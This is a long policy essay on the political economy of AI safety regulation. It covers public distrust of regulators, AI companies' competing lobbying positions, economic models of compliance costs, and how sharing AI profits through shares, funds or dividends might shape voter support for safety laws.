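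Distrust of government can also shift with elections. Kuziemko and colleagues note that conservatives trusted the executive branch more than liberals did under George W. Bush, but less in the researchers' own data from Barack Obama's presidency. A regulator that one party's voters accept may lose their trust when the other party wins the presidency, even if its staff and methods stay the same.

In the seven-country experiment, people's trust in government was more clearly related to their views on who should make the rules than to whether they wanted rules at all. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high trust in government favoured government authorities over technology firms more strongly than people with low trust did. They had not planned this comparison in advance and made several others like it, so the finding needs to be replicated. But it fits the evidence on the minimum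 wage and food stamps, where distrust reduced support for programmes the government would run itself.

Distrust may therefore leave the demand for safety rules intact, or even raise it, while weakening support for the agency that has to enforce them. An agency that evaluates AI models needs a budget, well-paid specialists and the freedom to judge new risks as they appear. Voters who think officials serve the industry have reasons to oppose both the high salaries and the freedom. They may prefer rules that leave officials little to decide, such as a flat ban or a moratorium on data centres. In the model of regulation, too, refusing everybody is the only safe option because officials can't tell good applicants from bad ones. Testing is meant to tell safe AI systems from dangerous ones, but the results won't reassure people who distrust the testers.

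This could make a law easier to pass and still reduce the chance that it works. The bill in the earlier illustration had an 18% chance of passing, surviving and being enforced. Suppose distrust raises its chance of passing from 50% to 60%, but lowers the chance of enforcement from 60% to 40% because the legislature won't fund the agency. The overall chance falls to about 14%.

Support for safety and support for a public regulator also come from somewhat different people. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 elite respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 respondents who had none of these. The elite respondents' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker, while their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. This comparison was also unplanned, and most of the elite respondents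 were presumably not policymakers. But if policy follows the affluent more closely than everyone else, as some research on the United States suggests, legislators will hear less demand for safety than there is among the public as a whole. A politician who wants a strong safety agency would need to persuade well-off voters that safety should come before innovation, and persuade everyone else that the agency would serve their interests.

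## When AI companies disagree about regulation

A safety rule rarely costs every AI company the same amount, and some companies may profit from it. Suppose a rule would reduce the industry's total profit by $600 million a year. If five firms each lost $120 million, all of them would have a reason to oppose it. But if three firms lost $300 million each and two gained $150 million each, the total would be the same, and the two winners would have a reason to support the rule. Legislators would then hear from companies on both sides.

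How the gains are divided among AI companies matters as well as how large they are. Some companies sell access to a model they keep on their own computers, while others give a model away and earn money by selling advertising or computing power. A rule can threaten one of these businesses and barely affect another.

### Why a company might support a rule

If a new law required every AI developer to run safety tests costing $10 million a year, a large developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them. A small developer with revenue of $40 million and profit of $6 million would spend 25% of its revenue, start losing money and close. If the large developer picked up $30 million of the small one's sales and kept half as profit, it would gain $15 million, $5 million more than it spent on the tests.

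Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. The strategy can easily fail. If the large firm picks up only $10 million of the sales, it ends up $5 million worse off. The strategy makes more sense against many small rivals or one that might grow.

The advantage large developers get from regulation also depends on the compliance cost being fixed. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. A €400,000 bill would take a fifth of a startup's €2 million budget but a very small share of a large developer's. A 17% increase would burden both in proportion to their spending, so size would give no advantage.

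A company that profits from a rule may find allies who want the rule for moral reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after US laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. The R Street Institute applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that the two groups need not coordinate.

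Suppose the advocates would accept either of two versions of the testing law. In one, every developer pays $10 million. In the other, a public body runs the same tests and charges 0.1% of revenue, so the large firm still pays $10 million but the small one pays $40,000 and survives. The large firm gains $5 million from the first version and loses $10 million from the second. It will push for the first, and the advocates may agree in order to keep a powerful ally. The coalition's influence is therefore likely to show in details such as who pays.

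A company can also support a rule because its competitors would have to follow it too. Suppose testing costs $10 million a year and would save the large firm $20 million a year in expected accident losses. If the firm tested alone, product delays would cost it $50 million in profit lost to an equally large rival, leaving it $40 million worse off overall. If the law makes both firms test, neither loses sales to the other and each gains $10 million. The small firm still pays $10 million, and if it saves only $1 million in accident losses, the law wipes out its profit.

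In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a plan for leading developers and governments to slow AI development together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also said he supported pacing it. Other technology leaders took offense at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

A company's position on exempting small developers can help distinguish these motives. A firm that wants to drive out small rivals should oppose exempting them, but one that fears only its large rivals has little reason to object. The strictest duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. That counts against the idea that Anthropic was using the bill to shut out startups, though it may still have expected the law to cost its large rivals more.

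### What the companies ask for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five large developers. The table summarises its findings. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models.

| Company | Before a model's release | Outside audits | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block dangerous ones | Yes, with measures such as random assignment to keep assessors independent | Opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal |
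| OpenAI | CAISI becomes the main tester; no position on blocking | Yes, every state law should require them | A step towards a national standard |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yes, annually, at first checking whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator licenses models, and the data centres used for training | Only as part of licensing | Its president has criticised the current patchwork |
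| Meta | No review; the government sees partly trained models instead | Not mentioned | – |

Some commercial motive can be found for almost any position a company takes, so the positions that seem to cost it money are the most informative. Anthropic has taken some of these. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, while OpenAI and Google supported it because they thought a hodgepodge of state laws would stifle innovation. A single set of national rules would probably have been cheaper for Anthropic too. An agency that could block releases might also hold back a product worth billions to Anthropic.

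But Anthropic already runs many of the tests it wants the law to require, so it would spend less on compliance than a rival starting from nothing. Business customers may also prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging startups.

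In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had won out. After other safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

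Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's draft bill put its published proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that circulating such a draft shows lawmakers what a company would settle for. The weak text could reflect a commercial motive or a guess about what Congress would pass. Either way, a company's draft clauses are better evidence of what it will accept than its statements of principle.

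A year after backing the ban on state laws, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety requirements and supporting some state legislation. It may have become more worried about the risks. It may also have concluded that state laws were coming anyway and wanted them to be similar because it has customers in every state.

A Massachusetts bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about the bill, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic also disagreed with Google. All three companies say they favour outside audits, but that agreement did not settle how often audits should happen or how much they should examine.

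Google's plan for audits that first check a company's own process would suit a firm with a large compliance department. These audits could also start sooner than ones that depend on immature safety tests. The data centre licences Microsoft proposes would be easier to obtain for a company that already runs many data centres, but they would also put Microsoft's own centres under a regulator's control.

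Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Meta also has a commercial reason to oppose review before release. It published its Llama models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make the models work. A developer can't recall such a model, so a regulator can only stop it before publication. Still, Meta's alternative, which is to give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff, would also cost money.

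Smaller open-weight developers face the same problem with less money. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Its members say open models help researchers and speed up innovation, but an exception would also spare them much of the bill's cost. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, competitors such as Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, have pushed back against the leading laboratories' calls for regulation.

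Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders fund the super PAC network Leading the Future, own shares in many startups. A fixed compliance cost could put several of those startups out of business at once, so the investors have a financial reason to oppose rules that impose one. Their reason to oppose SB 1047 is less obvious, because the bill would have applied only to very expensive models. Investors could reply that many startups build on free models from larger developers and would suffer if the law made those developers stop releasing them.

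### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture. Safety rules could shut out smaller developers and reduce competition, and Metcalf criticizes existing proposals for preventing this. The R Street Institute, which prefers private governance, adds that leading developers have good reason to want protection. Five or six companies have taken turns at the frontier, with about ten more close behind, and the price of models of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023. The firms that new rules would keep out may not exist yet, in which case they can't lobby against the rules.

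In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) worry about the opposite outcome, too little regulation. They argue that companies use safety techniques to steer governments away from binding law and towards voluntary standards, though they don't claim that the techniques protect no one. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs safeguards, but also say that the science of testing is too immature for detailed legislation. In 2024, for example, Amodei called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* also worried mainly that capture would produce too little regulation.

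The record on SB 1047 is evidence against the idea that leading developers want safety laws as a shield. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that large parts of the industry fought hard against even this narrow bill. Ball, who opposes centralised regulation, also notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers. But companies can oppose one bill and seek advantages in another, so these examples don't refute Metcalf's warning.

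The main reply to the objection is to exempt small developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that most AI thresholds have used the amount of computation in training, such as 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. A law that applies only above such a threshold can't directly raise costs for a startup below it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that any organisation able to pay for that much computation can probably afford compliance, which would cost a small fraction of what it spends on development.

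The relative burden of testing depends on how far above the regulatory threshold a developer is. A $10 million test would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model, but 10% to the cost of a $100 million one. A growing company might stay just below the threshold to avoid the extra cost, leaving the leading firms with one fewer serious competitor.

Thresholds can also fail to track risk. Risk usually rises gradually, as the California report says, but a legal threshold divides developers into two groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites computation in pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, as an example of a measure that can go wrong. It also warns that small startups unable to undergo even a basic audit might not launch their products. It considers letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions, but that requires a trusted, expert agency, which governments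 find hard to build.

Large companies may seek exemptions that benefit them. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final law exempts open-source systems, except in cases such as high-risk uses. Yew and Judge note that companies benefit from the vague definition of "open source". Meta called its Llama models open source, although others disputed this. A large company would find it harder to qualify for an exemption based on revenue than for one based on how it releases its models.

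### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Rules also divide the companies that build general models from those that adapt them for hospitals, law firms or banks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that improves it and sells the result. Each can spend money to improve performance and safety, buyers pay more for a product that performs better or is safer, and the companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.

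In their simplest example, the companies split the revenue equally. With x as the safety the developer adds and y as what the specialist adds, the safety part of each company's payoff is:

Developer: ½(x + y) − x²

Specialist: ½(x + y) − y²

Performance works in the same way and adds 0.1875 to each payoff in every case. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that point another unit costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The table shows the results for two kinds of regulation, calculated from these formulas.

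| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Product must reach 0.4; no rule for developer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A minimum of 0.4 lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer knows that the specialist must reach the minimum even if the developer contributes nothing, so it stops contributing to safety, and the specialist does only what the law requires. The specialist's payoff falls by about 39%, while the developer's rises slightly. A general-purpose developer could therefore have a commercial reason to prefer rules on how others use its AI model, although the economic model doesn't establish that this explains any real company's position.

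When the minimum applies to both companies, each can invest more in safety without fear that the other will leave the work to it. Safety doubles, and both companies earn about 17% more than without regulation. They can't reach this outcome by promising to do more, because each would gain by breaking its promise. Laufer and colleagues proved that rules that raise both safety and earnings exist across a broad class of cost functions, and their simulations found both gains even when the companies could renegotiate how to share the revenue.

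The finding that a weak rule on users can reduce companies' safety effort assumes that buyers pay for safety. If nobody pays to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders, companies make no effort to begin with, so a weak rule can't reduce it. Most of the analysis also has only one developer and one specialist, so no company can gain by raising a competitor's costs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a different model, in which minimum standards for downstream products don't reduce safety investment unless they are so strict that the developer leaves the market. Rules on users therefore don't always backfire, but the risk is worth checking for when drafting one.

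### When a few companies are easier to regulate than many

A concentrated industry is easier to regulate when at least one leading company can accept the rule. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, resisted controls for years but supported international limits in 1986, a year before governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. It was researching substitutes, which would sell better if every producer had to switch. Researchers still disagree about how much the prospect of those sales influenced DuPont, but its support made it harder to argue that the limits were impossible to meet.

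An industry of many small firms can still mount strong opposition to regulation. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, car dealers won an exemption from most of its authority, but the largest banks did not. Free riding is a serious problem for small firms, but the dealers had effective trade associations and were local businesses in communities across the country, so legislators found them much harder to oppose than Wall Street. If thousands of local companies built frontier models, a testing law might meet similar resistance.

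When the leading firms all oppose a regulation, concentration makes it harder to pass because they can easily fund a joint campaign. The positions of the five developers suggest that a requirement to publish safety plans and report incidents would divide them less than an agency that could block releases. Creating such an agency would need support from outside the industry, because one or two willing companies may not outweigh the rest.

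Supervising a few firms also protects the public only while no one else is building dangerous models. Those firms need scarce chips, so a government could require them to accept oversight in exchange for access. If cheaper training lets hundreds of small developers reach the same capabilities, a regulator that watches only the five largest companies will miss most of the risk, and exempting small developers will become harder to defend.

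## Whether sharing the gains makes regulation easier or harder

A government could spread AI's gains through taxes, cash payments or a public fund that owns shares. Each would change who loses money when a safety rule cuts the industry's profits. Private owners would have less reason to oppose such a rule, but the payments would give millions of recipients a reason to oppose it too.

In the earlier example of a testing rule, a firm that bore half the industry's $6 billion cost could spend $20 million on a campaign against the rule and expect to gain $30 million in return. If the government taxed away half of AI profits, the gain would be only $15 million after tax, less than the campaign cost. This assumes that the firm can't deduct the campaign from its taxable profit. US corporate income tax already disallows that deduction for lobbying.

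If a public fund took half the firm's shares instead, the campaign would still be profitable for private shareholders, because they would get half the gain but also bear half the cost. The company's lobbying would fall only if the fund used its votes to stop it. A founder who gives to a super PAC out of personal wealth would have less reason to give, because the founder would still pay for the whole donation but get half the former benefit.

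If the fund divides its half of the profits equally among the example's 120 million households, the rule would reduce each household's payment by $25 a year. A household that values the rule's protection at $100 would still benefit overall, but one that notices only $20 of protection would now oppose the rule. This is a real risk because people can see a dividend in their bank account but not the accident that a test prevented.

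Sharing the gains might also make voters trust the government more, and so be more willing to pay for a safety agency. Or it might calm the anger that put AI on the political agenda. Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that President Trump has argued for government stakes in AI companies partly on the grounds that Americans will like AI more if they benefit from it.

### What owning shares does to voters

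Finland provides a large-scale test. In the early 1990s, 17 of its local telephone companies were mutuals, owned by their customers, and three of these later became listed companies. More than 400,000 customer-owners of those three received listed shares in place of their certificates, and about 120,000 of them had not owned listed shares before. Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2016) found that the right-of-centre vote in the affected areas rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

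These people had swapped one form of ownership for another and had not been given anything new. An earlier version of the paper, *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (2013), calculates that a one-point cut in the tax rate would have been worth only about 60 cents a year to a new shareholder. Kaustia and colleagues therefore suggest that holding listed shares shifted people's attention. The three companies chose to convert, so their areas may have differed from others, but the result held when the researchers compared those areas with places that had similar characteristics and earlier voting trends.

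An experiment in England bears more directly on attitudes to regulation. Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo report in VoxEU that they recruited 2,700 adults, 60% of whom had never invested in shares, and randomly assigned 1,560 of them to six weeks of investing. Some traded company shares with £50 of real money, while others used pretend money or bet on assets linked to American sports teams.

People who traded real shares with real money moved to the right on questions about fairness, inequality and luck, by 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They also moved to the right on market regulation and taxation, but not on help for the unemployed. The researchers found no clear effect from trading with pretend money or trading the sports assets. People's investment returns made little difference, and most of the change in values remained a year later.

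However, shareholding doesn't always make people more conservative. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018; journal version 2019) randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to a control group or to a group that received assets worth about $50 or $100. The second group could trade Israeli or Palestinian assets for up to seven weeks before and around the 2015 election. Participants reported their votes in a separate series of surveys, so that they would not connect the political questions with the investments.

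The investors were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to vote for parties that wanted to restart peace talks, and 4 to 5 points less likely to vote for parties sceptical of talks. In the control group, 25% supported the parties that wanted talks. The investors had come to see conflict as a larger risk to the economy. They were not simply voting to protect their money, because the effect on votes was at least as strong among those who no longer held the assets on election day.

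A serious AI accident would also threaten share prices, so AI shareholders might want rules to prevent one if they thought about that risk at least as much as about the rules' effect on next quarter's profits. Neither experiment tested whether they would. In England, where participants were asked about regulation directly, investors became less favourable to it.

The size of the stake may matter less than whether people follow its value. In the Israeli study, $50 of assets had almost as much effect as $100, and participants had a reason to check prices every week. Someone with a few dollars of Anthropic shares in a retirement fund they never look at may hardly react.

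### When the money goes to a place

Gas drilling is one case in which gains spread through a district. *The Broad Impact of a Narrow Conflict* (Cooper, Kim and Urpelainen, 2018) examines the Marcellus Shale, a gas formation in the north-eastern United States. New drilling methods suddenly made its gas profitable in the late 2000s. Energy companies took some of the profits, but landowners also made money by selling drilling rights, and the public received royalties and taxes.

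Cooper and colleagues compared neighbouring congressional districts on either side of the formation's edge, before the boom (2003–04) and after it began (2010–11). House votes from districts with shale became 15 to 20 percentage points less likely to favour the environment, relative to votes from neighbouring districts. The drop was 18 points on energy and drilling and 7 points on environmental issues unrelated to shale gas, although the difference between the two could be due to chance.

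The evidence that sitting members had changed their minds was only weak. Instead, shale districts became 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to elect a Republican, relative to the trend in neighbouring districts, and the new members opposed environmental rules generally. Similarly, a district that prospers from data centres could elect a member who protects them and also opposes model testing. That depends on the parties taking opposite sides, as they had on the environment. The parties are less clearly divided on AI, as Republican senator Josh Hawley's support for a data-centre moratorium shows.

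Alaska has shared oil money with its residents since 1982, when the Alaska Permanent Fund began paying almost all of them a yearly dividend. Voters created the fund in 1976, and at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into it. The fund invests around the world, and the traditional dividend formula averages its earnings over five years, so a new limit on drilling would barely change the next payment.

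The dividend has not made Alaskans consistent defenders of the oil industry. The legislature raised oil taxes sharply in 2007 and cut them in 2013, and in 2020 voters rejected higher taxes on the largest fields by about 58% to 42%. Oil also provides jobs and much of the state's revenue, so the dividend's effect on these decisions can't be isolated.

Alaskans do defend the dividend itself. In 1999, 83% voted against using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising larger payments. If an AI dividend became as popular, its source would matter because voters would defend whatever they thought it depended on.

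Data-centre builders make smaller offers to the towns where they want to build. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, and said it would not ask for local property-tax breaks. Other developers have offered money for schools, roads or parks. Microsoft's promise mostly spares residents a cost, whereas money for parks gives them a small share of the gains.

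Such offers don't always work. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres pay so much local tax that the county has been able to lower the rate for homeowners. Its board still voted in March 2025 to end developers' automatic right to build them in certain zones. Payment can even reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear-waste site nearby, and 51% said yes. When the economists added a yearly payment, support fell to 25%. The researchers concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty.

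Even if a deal succeeded, the models inside the building would still be untested. Safety advocates might also lose allies if the deal satisfied neighbours who had been angry about their bills.

### Paying people for what they lose

Governments can compensate people harmed by a technology, or people who bear the cost of a rule. These two kinds of payment could have opposite effects on safety regulation.

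Since 1962, US trade adjustment assistance has offered retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs because of imports. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) found that job losses from foreign competition hurt the president's party more than other job losses did. Between 2000 and 2004, the damage was smaller in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help. If aid to workers displaced by AI had the same effect, voters would punish politicians less for not regulating the industry.

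The aid reached few people, though. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, estimated that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government payments by about $58 per person in the affected area. Only 23 cents of that came from trade adjustment assistance, and most of the rest came from programmes such as disability, retirement and medical benefits. The authority to approve new workers for trade adjustment assistance lapsed in July 2022. A promise to help workers after AI layoffs could lapse in the same way once companies have what they want.

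Carbon-tax rebates compensate people for what a rule costs them. The government taxes fossil fuels and gives much of the money back in equal payments, so households that use little fuel come out ahead. In principle, this should turn many opponents of the tax into supporters.

In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support*, Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) tested this in Canada and Switzerland. They surveyed the same Canadians five times, before, during and after the introduction of the 2019 tax and rebate, and ran a large survey in Switzerland. Many people in both countries didn't know they received a rebate, and those who did often underestimated it. Switzerland pays its rebate as a discount on health-insurance premiums, which is easy to miss.

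The researchers then told some people how much they really received. Support rose modestly in Switzerland, but the information may have reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Party loyalty shaped people's views of the rebate more than the amount did. In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate. Canada's government ended its consumer carbon tax in April 2025 after a long Conservative campaign against it, even though most households got back more than they paid directly.

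The 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* points out that carbon taxes raise fuel bills immediately, while their benefits come much later. The benefits of an AI testing law are equally distant, but households would only see slightly more expensive or delayed products, which few people would notice. Legislators may therefore have less need to offer the public payments in return for its support. AI companies and their investors would notice the law's effects most, and an equal payment to every citizen would not win them over.

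### The proposals for AI

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock, and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a state owns. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies that also do other business would have to separate out their AI operations.

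Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices and that a 5% dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission would manage the fund's shares and vote them to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

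Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the loss, not the federal government. This is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. But voters would notice if a 40% fall in the fund's value cut a 5% dividend from about $1,030 to about $620.

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a slower transfer in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and every adult would receive cash and company stock, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026). If companies issued new shares to do this, a shareholder who started with 10% and bought no more would own about 7.8% after ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman has since called for a public wealth vehicle, and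 that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that taxes on AI companies could fund a universal basic income.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI may want public investment as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects from the right that a government with large stakes in AI companies would have a reason to keep them from failing. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits.

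Kimball's objection has a precedent in nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. A law that creates an AI fund could likewise keep the fund's managers out of safety decisions, though the legislators who oversee both the fund and the safety regulator would still want the dividend to grow.

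A tax on AI profits would avoid making the government an owner, but at first it might raise too little. In the monopoly version of Jackson and Kanik's model, early profits are too small to compensate the workers AI displaces, so the government must also tax the engineers and researchers whose pay is rising. Profits later grow enough to cover the whole cost. A profits tax would also collect much more from NVIDIA than from the leading laboratories while the laboratories are still losing money, whereas a stock transfer works even on a company that has never made a profit.

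### What polls promise and what voters did

In a June 2026 survey by the research firm Verasight, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). InvestmentNews reports that support was still 64% when the question named Sanders as a backer. In the same survey, 89% wanted companies to publish their internal safety tests, and 81% wanted the government to be able to block releases it considered too risky. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents supported both the stock transfer and the power to block releases. For now, many people see sharing and safety as compatible, but none of them yet receives a dividend that a blocked release could reduce.

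Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that majorities of Democrats (75%), Republicans (62%) and independents (57%) favour a direct financial benefit for everyone. Almost every group's first choice was cash from a tax on AI profits. The youngest respondents preferred public stakes, share transfers, and investment in retraining and AI safety.

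California's Proposition 40 tested support for taxing large fortunes, many of them from technology. It proposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, with 90% of the money going to health care. In an October poll, 45% of registered voters were in favour and 43% were against. As of the 9 November count, 52.9% had voted no, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

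Opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters. The main opposition committee raised more than $333 million, including over $100 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Voters had other reasons to hesitate. The union behind the measure expected it to raise about $100 billion, but researchers at the Hoover Institution estimated $30 billion and thought the state would lose money overall as billionaires left. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page had started moving away before the cut-off date. A national tax would be harder to escape, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

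The result suggests caution about Verasight's 69%, because its respondents answered before any company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars telling them what might go wrong. It doesn't show that voters would reject an AI dividend, since Proposition 40 covered billionaires from every industry and would not have sent anyone a cheque. On the same day, places in several other states voted to restrict data centres.

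Californians also passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property. It led by 2.6 percentage points with about 96% of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires gave the campaign $159 million, but its advertisements promised to protect pensions and retirement accounts. Firefighters' and police unions supported the measure.

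Nobody has measured how many votes that message won, but it shows how ordinary people's savings can be used to argue for protecting much larger fortunes. If every American received an AI dividend, companies could run similar advertisements against a safety law and truthfully say that the law might reduce the payment.

### Cash or shares, tied or independent

The table compares five ways to pay each person $1,000 a year. It assumes that a strict safety rule cuts AI profits and share prices by 10%, and that payments change in proportion.

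| Source of the payment | Closest example | Fall in the payment |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares that each person owns | Altman's 2021 plan | $100, and the shares lose value |
| Public fund that owns AI shares | Sanders's bill | $100 |
| Cash from a tax on AI profits | First choice in Just Capital's poll | $100 |
| Public fund with a tenth of its money in AI | Alaska's dividend | $10 |
| Fixed cash payment from general taxes | Universal basic income | None |

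Giving people individual shares looks like the worst option for safety rules. Shares tie people's income to the industry, and the Finnish and English studies suggest that owning them can also change political views by more than the money would explain. If people instead receive cash from a profits tax, a rule that lowers profits costs them the same $100, but they have no share price to watch. A fixed payment gives them no direct reason to oppose the rule, though a government that funds the payment with an AI tax would have to replace the lost revenue.

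A fund could weaken the tie, though not remove it, by basing its dividend on average earnings over five years, as Alaska traditionally has. The payment would then fall by only about $20 in the first year after the rule. The fund could also gradually replace AI shares with others until AI was a small part of its holdings.

Selling its AI shares would leave the fund less able to promote safety, because it would lose the votes that come with them. Sanders's commission could in principle use those votes to make a company test a model or delay a release, even if Congress had passed no safety law. But the more AI shares the public holds to gain this power, the more its dividend depends on the companies it is supposed to restrain.

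Companies already separate votes from profits. Newsweek reports that Meta agreed to give Mark Zuckerberg non-voting shares he could sell to pay the California tax without losing control of the company. A government could do the reverse and hold a special share that carries a veto over dangerous releases but pays no dividend. Britain kept similar "golden shares" in several companies it privatised in the 1980s, mainly to block unwanted takeovers. The public could then receive its money from a diversified fund, and the officials who held the veto would have no dividend to protect.

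## From public anger to safety law

Voters who are angry about layoffs, power bills or children's safety usually want a law about that particular problem. Connecticut recently passed a law requiring companies that announce mass layoffs to tell the state whether the cuts are connected to their use of AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reports that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz want AI companies to let parents control how children use chatbots. Neither measure would require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

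Other demands can also take up the time that a safety bill needs. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety.

A popular bill must then get past everyone with the power to stop it. In the US Congress, committee chairs and party leaders decide which bills get a vote, most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators, and the president can veto whatever passes. Opponents can block a bill by winning at any one of these veto points.

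Public attention also tends to run out before regulators finish their work. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm about a problem rises suddenly, then fades as people learn what a solution would cost or get bored. Regulators may need years to write the technical rules under a new law, and by then most of the people still following the subject work for the industry.

### What legislators propose when they talk about AI and jobs

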